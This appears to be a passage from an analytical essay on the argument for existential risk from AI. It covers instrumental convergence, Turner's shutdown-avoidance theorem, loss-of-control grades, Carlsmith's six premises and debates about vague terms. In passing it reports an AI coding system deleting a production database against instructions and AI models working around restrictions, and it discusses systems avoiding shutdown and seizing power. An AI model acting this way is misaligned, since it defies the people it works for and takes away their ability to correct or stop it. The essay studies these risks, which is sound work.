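Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a very strong claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". On this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful doesn't establish this, because an agent might find power useful without being willing to do terrible things to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

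Thorstad examines two leading defenses of the claim and finds both too weak, though he allows that there may be others. The informal defense is that AI systems will be misaligned, but misalignment can be minor. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, yet it would be very unlikely to disempower humanity as a result. The known cases in which training produced the wrong goal are also far milder than the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

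He also ran a small test, telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task, since the Claude models that worked around restrictions in 2026 could presumably have explained why they shouldn't.

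Alex Turner (the critic of "word games") and colleagues gave the formal defense in a 2021 paper. They proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to the states a system can be in, the system tends to do better by keeping more states within reach. A system that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so most assignments favor avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favor going there. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad also notes that shuffling a decent person's values would usually produce a criminal, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly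 became one.

Dreamland is also a problem for permuted inclusion, since a big enough Dreamland contains a relabeled copy of the options outside it. Absolute power avoids this problem because it includes everything Dreamland offers. The point about shuffled values is more damaging, because real developers don't choose goals at random. Tarsney accepts this and says he has given no argument that real AI systems' goals will be close to random.

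The meaning of "power" changes during the argument, which is easy to miss. In Turner's theorem, "power" is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could want this in order to save the whales. In the conclusion of the risk argument, "power" means power over humanity. To connect the two, the argument needs the premise that the agent has a goal that conflicts with humans staying in charge, and wants it enough to act. Thorstad shows that two prominent attempts to establish this premise fail, which leaves a serious gap but isn't evidence that the premise is false. He may also be asking for too much, since Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about "a wide range" of agents and the fast route needs only one agent.

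### How much control has to be lost

Grace complained that the argument seems to treat "control" as zero-sum. Tarsney shows that it need not be, using the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it. How far control is zero-sum therefore depends on how far people's goals conflict. The basic argument doesn't have to assume that control is always zero-sum, because if its second step is true, there is such a conflict.

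Definitions of "loss of control" also differ in how much control humans have to lose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On a literal reading, this already happens. For example, one AI coding system deleted a production database after being told not to change anything. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, under which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

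To find out what people have in mind, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate their economic cost. They then proposed three grades, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

| Grade | What happens | Estimated cost | Scenarios |
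|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Under about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict | The greatest possible harm, and permanent, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion (illustrative) | 4 |

The lower boundary is the highest economic threshold for a national-level event in a US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe.

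The basic argument requires Strict loss of control. If an AI system started a war that people eventually stopped, the war could kill millions, but the loss of control would be Bounded. The outcome in the argument's conclusion is worse and permanent, so most of the concrete scenarios in the literature fall short of it.

Stix and colleagues' measure of strict loss of control also leaves out an important case. They exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is too uncertain, and they use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Their graph therefore has no place for a loss of control that is permanent but has a low cost. The gradual route might end this way, with people alive and still the legal owners of the economy, but never again able to change its course. That could count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. Whether it would depends on what the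 AI systems did with their control, and therefore on the claim about bad goals.

The grades also help in judging current evidence. The minor unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October 2026 are Deviations. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse failures. But anyone who cites these actions to support the basic argument has to show that the same failures would become irreversible and far more harmful as systems grow more capable.

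## Whether imprecise premises can support a probability

Anyone who puts a probability on the basic argument has to decide what its terms mean, or at least keep one reading of them in mind throughout. The AI Impacts rewrite gives no numbers. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which came out more than a year before Grace's post, is the fullest attempt to define the terms and estimate the probability of each premise.

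### Carlsmith's six premises

In place of "superhuman" and "goal-directed", Carlsmith uses three properties that an AI system might have:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it uses models of the world to work out how to achieve its objectives, and then acts on the plan.
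- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent fairly accurately what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

A system with all three properties is an "APS system" (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A thermostat doesn't qualify because it doesn't plan. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, does plan, but it models only the game, so it lacks strategic awareness. An APS system doesn't have to maximize expected utility or have simple, unchanging goals, so it falls somewhere in the middle of Grace's spectrum, but it must also understand power.

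The six premises all concern what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
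| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the individual premises.

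Some of these terms are more precise than Grace's. A trillion dollars is a definite amount, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith admits that other terms are vague. He calls his standard for advanced capability imprecise, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also leaves "intended" vague. If designers deploy a system they think will probably seek power, he counts its power-seeking as unintended, but he says there is no real principle behind this choice. He doesn't think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market, but he still gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" would leave readers with even less idea of what he believes.

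The imprecision of "advanced capability" matters more now than it did in 2021, when Carlsmith thought that existing systems fell short on planning, strategic awareness or both. The agents of 2026 do plan, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so one reader could argue that the first premise is already true. Another could reply that proving theorems brings little power, and that an APS system is supposed to automate the relevant tasks almost completely. If we take the first two premises as settled, the other four figures give about 10% instead of 5%. (Carlsmith would presumably want to revise those figures too.)

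### What imprecision does to the number

Suppose, using invented figures, that the third premise has a probability of 0.2 on a strict reading of its terms and 0.6 on a loose one. With Carlsmith's figures for the other five premises, the product ranges from 2.6% to 7.7%. If the fifth premise also varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the product ranges from 1.3% to 11.6%. Each premise that varies threefold triples the ratio of the highest product to the lowest, so if all six did, the highest would be 729 times the lowest.

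However, these extremes combine the lowest figure for one premise with the lowest for the other, and changing the reading often makes one premise more likely and another less likely. Suppose we count only severe cases as "seeking power". The third premise becomes less likely, but the fifth becomes more likely, because any systems that do qualify are more dangerous. If the strict reading gives the two premises 0.2 and 0.6, and the loose reading gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the product of all the premises is 3.9% either way. An imprecise term may therefore have little effect on the conclusion, as long as we keep to one reading throughout. Carlsmith similarly notes that people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind, but one person can keep to one interpretation.

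When he tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. These ranges mix doubts about the facts with doubts about what the premises' wording means, and he doesn't separate them.

Changing the reading partway through the argument does more harm. A two-premise version of the argument, again with invented numbers, illustrates this. The probability that superhuman systems will be goal-directed is 0.95 in at least the weak sense and 0.3 in the strict sense. Strictly goal-directed systems are also weakly goal-directed, so the probability that superhuman systems will be only weakly goal-directed is 0.65. The probability of a bad outcome is 0.8 if the systems are strictly goal-directed and 0.1 if they are only weakly so.

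Someone who thinks of the weak sense when judging the first premise and the strict sense when judging the second will calculate

0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Keeping the two senses apart gives

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.65 × 0.1) = 0.305,

or about 0.31. The equivocation makes the bad outcome look about two and a half times as likely as it is, and it is easy to miss because 0.95 and 0.8 are each reasonable answers to some question. It also tends to push the estimate upward, since people naturally read each premise in the way that makes it plausible. But the corrected figure is still large. On these numbers, removing the equivocation turns a probable catastrophe into nearly a one-in-three chance of one.

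Carlsmith warns that it is possible to "conflate weaker vs. stronger concepts at different points in one's reasoning". His argument relies on the prediction that a planner with bad objectives will seek power when power would help. He tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that this prediction would hold, and it may not hold for looser versions of these concepts. His definitions make the later premises more secure but the earlier ones less so, because the more a system has to do to count as a planner, the less certain it is that anyone will need to build one. The 80% for the second premise is therefore usable only if he had the demanding sense in mind when he chose it.

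### Statements that are true by degrees

This arithmetic assumes that each premise, once we fix its reading, is either true or false. Bayesians hold that credences, or degrees of belief that a statement is true, should obey the laws of probability and change with new evidence according to Bayes' rule. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged the true-or-false assumption, arguing that most statements in ordinary language are true only to some degree or in some contexts. "There's a grocery store 500 meters from my house" can be roughly true without being exactly true. If someone thirsty asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, "yes" is a poor answer when the only water is inside an eggplant.

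Ngo's most useful example is "the Earth is a sphere", which is mostly true. It is exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its center. Together these statements imply that the Earth has no mountains, so reasoning from a mostly true statement can lead to an absurd one. Ngo concludes that we should evaluate whole models instead of single statements. A spherical model of the Earth is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it is good for astronomy but terrible for deciding where to ski. He thinks Bayesian reasoning works in the special case where we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true. He thinks superintelligence is not such a case, and that nobody should be very confident about it.

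The basic argument could go wrong by treating a roughly true premise as exactly true. It might be mostly true that some future system is a utility maximizer, and it is exactly true that a utility maximizer never passes up a better way to get what it wants. It doesn't follow that the system will never pass one up. Whether it does depends on the habits and scruples that make it unlike a maximizer.

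The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that degrees of truth don't help. People interpret "large" differently in different contexts, and a single degree of truth for "it's large" loses that information. The error in "500 meters" is a distance, so we should measure it in meters. Wentworth thinks probability theory can handle uncertainty about meaning as it handles any other uncertainty.

Ngo and Wentworth argued over an example of Ngo's, in which a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend might or might not mean to include a future in which people have altered their genes so much that they are a new species, live on as software, or are frozen awaiting revival. Ngo says there is no fact of the matter, because the friend had never thought about these cases. Wentworth treats the meaning of the sentence as an unknown quantity, and the words, the conversation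 and anything the friend says later as evidence about it. He says some uncertainty might remain even if we knew the complete physical state of the friend's brain, but this is consistent with the mathematics. Similarly, a little uncertainty about the temperature of an ideal gas remains even when we know the speed of every particle.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead in 100 years, and a 10% chance that everyone will be uploaded instead. If we think it 30% likely that the friend's word "extinct" covers uploading, the probability that the friend is right is 0.10 + (0.3 × 0.10) = 0.13. That is a valid probability, but it isn't much use for deciding what to do, which requires the two separate 10% figures and a view on how bad it would be to be uploaded.

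Ngo later answered that vagueness differs from uncertainty because only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. If someone expresses the vagueness of "sphere" by giving "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9, they must give at least as much credence to the plainly false claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its center.

This is less damaging to Wentworth than it looks, because the absurd result appears only if we change the meaning of "sphere" between the premises, as in the calculation that gave 0.76. If "sphere" means an exact sphere, the Earth isn't one. If it means a rough sphere, the Earth is one, but the points on a sphere's surface need only be roughly the same distance from its center.

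Wentworth's method therefore seems to work whenever we can list the possible readings. Ngo's objection is stronger when we can't, since the future may contain things that nobody had in mind when choosing the words. Their positions are also closer than they first appear. Wentworth accepts that probability theory offers little guidance on how to find good concepts, and denies only that it hinders the search. Ngo has since said that most formal accounts of degrees of truth seem useless, and that he should have begun with the point about models.

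Another participant proposed, as a practical standard, replacing vague words until the remaining vagueness no longer affects any important decision. The new words will be somewhat vague too, but this matters only if the decision depends on a borderline case.

### Whether the terms are good enough to act on

Ngo doubts that the terms used in AI strategy research, which tries to identify the main risks and what to do about them, meet even this standard. Around the turn of 2026 he listed "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "alignment", "human power grabs" and the "lock-in" of values among the terms he thinks are too vague or confused to be very useful. If asked whether the values that rule the future will be locked in, he would put most of his probability on something that fits neither "yes" nor "no" well. He thought that almost everything that matters about "extinction" might also lie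 in cases the word doesn't settle. But he didn't dismiss the case for AI takeover, which he called a great example of introducing new concepts, including instrumental convergence.

The researcher Ngo was debating accused him of jumping to the edge cases without arguing for them. In most of the traditional stories about AI risk, everyone literally dies, but if alignment succeeds, people who want to keep their biological bodies will probably be able to. Power grabs also have clear cases. Humans might train obedient AI systems to seize power for them, or a misaligned system might seize it when its developers had no such ambition. Both are plausible, and they call for different precautions. Ngo replied that he had raised the point about extinction only as a possibility, and he conceded that he had not fully argued the one about power grabs.

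The other researcher's argument is stronger. Borderline cases affect a forecast only to the extent that they are likely. If we assign 95% probability to futures that are clearly extinction or clearly not, the vagueness of "extinction" can change the estimate by at most five percentage points. To show that the word is too vague, Ngo would have to show that the borderline futures are likely.

The same researcher agreed that reaching a probability of doom above 90% plausibly takes a much deeper understanding, but said that the thresholds for action are much lower. This seems right for deciding whether to take the risk seriously. A 5% chance that a bridge will collapse is enough reason to close it, even if engineers disagree about what counts as a collapse. But while a modest probability can justify making an effort, it may not show which efforts would reduce the risk. Ngo worries that a consideration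 nobody has thought of can reverse a conclusion about what is helpful, and he thinks the AI safety movement has sped up AI development significantly.

In 2026 the AI researcher Thomas Larsen sorted some of this vocabulary into terms to drop and terms to keep. Larsen would drop "scheming", whose definition changes with the context, and "gradual disempowerment", which combines several threats with different solutions. Larsen would also drop "fast" and "slow" takeoff, which describe how quickly AI transforms the world. One definition of a slow takeoff is that economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is precise enough to check, but Larsen would still drop the term, seeing no reason to think about the worlds that meet the definition separately from those that don't. Larsen would rather forecast the dates of milestones, such as the automation of all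 AI research.

The terms Larsen would keep include existential risk, recursive self-improvement, AI control, AI alignment and "p(doom) from AI takeover", meaning the probability of an existential disaster caused by AI takeover. Larsen says that none of them is fully crisp but all are good enough to be very useful. Ngo had listed "alignment" as too vague, so even people who agree that concepts matter disagree about which ones are too vague.

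One reply called "fast" and "slow" takeoff bad names but defended the question behind them, whether progress will be smooth or sudden, which has divided people for about ten years. It rejected "p(doom)" as mostly a way to signal group membership, and added that a difference that sounds large, such as 30% against 90%, amounts to only a few bits of evidence. The calculation is correct, since the odds are 3 to 7 and 9 to 1, a ratio of 21, or about 4.4 bits. (Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% covers about 6 bits.) But a few bits can matter a great deal to a decision. A better complaint about p(doom) is that it hides where people disagree. Two people who both say 5% may give very different figures for Carlsmith's six premises, and those figures are more informative than their product.

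### What a formal model would have to include

A model that experts could analyze mathematically might settle some of these disputes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out what such a model would need in order to test one version of the argument, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The paper calls this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and takes no position on whether it is true. The version it studies concerns only unlimited optimization, so it doesn't indicate how much optimization would be dangerous or whether anyone could achieve that much.

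They explain their method with a rocket. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because it is pointing at the Moon's present position, and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model with a stationary Moon is no use for testing Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other respects. An inaccurate model with a moving Moon might be. Kovarik and colleagues derive their conditions for AI in the same way, one from each step of the argument:

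| Step in the argument | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| We can't fully specify our values, because concepts like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics | These concepts are not basic elements of the model (an action simply labeled "harm" won't do) |
| A badly specified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything for resources | The agent can modify or dismantle virtually everything |
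| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| A powerful enough agent will get around any restrictions | At least one of: other agents that respond flexibly, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or workings its designer doesn't know about |

Whatever the argument is, the model must meet two further conditions. Whoever builds or chooses it must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For each goal of interest, an outstanding team of experts must also be able to find a near-optimal strategy and prove it is near-optimal. If they can't, the model may still be useful for experiments, but not for rigorous proofs.

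The requirement that a model have provable strategies conflicts with the other conditions. The real world meets all the others, but nobody can solve it. Experts can solve some variants of poker, but poker fails at least one other condition, since a player can't dismantle the table for resources. Each condition seems to make a model more complex, so a model that met them all might be extremely hard to analyze. The alternative is to experiment, which may mean building the powerful AI that creates the danger. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

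They don't prove that no model can meet every condition, and they allow that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. Tarsney's work on power is an example of how this can help. It shows when an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose the more powerful option, though it couldn't test the whole argument because its outcomes are just letters.

The first condition is a problem for anyone who wants to make the argument fully precise. One of the argument's premises is that human concepts are hard to define exactly, so any goal we write down will leave something out. A model that defined "human" and "harm" exactly would be easier to analyze, but it would assume away the difficulty that is supposed to lead to catastrophe. Grace listed the vagueness of "alignment with human values" among the argument's weaknesses, but in this version the difficulty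 of saying exactly what we value is a reason to expect catastrophe.
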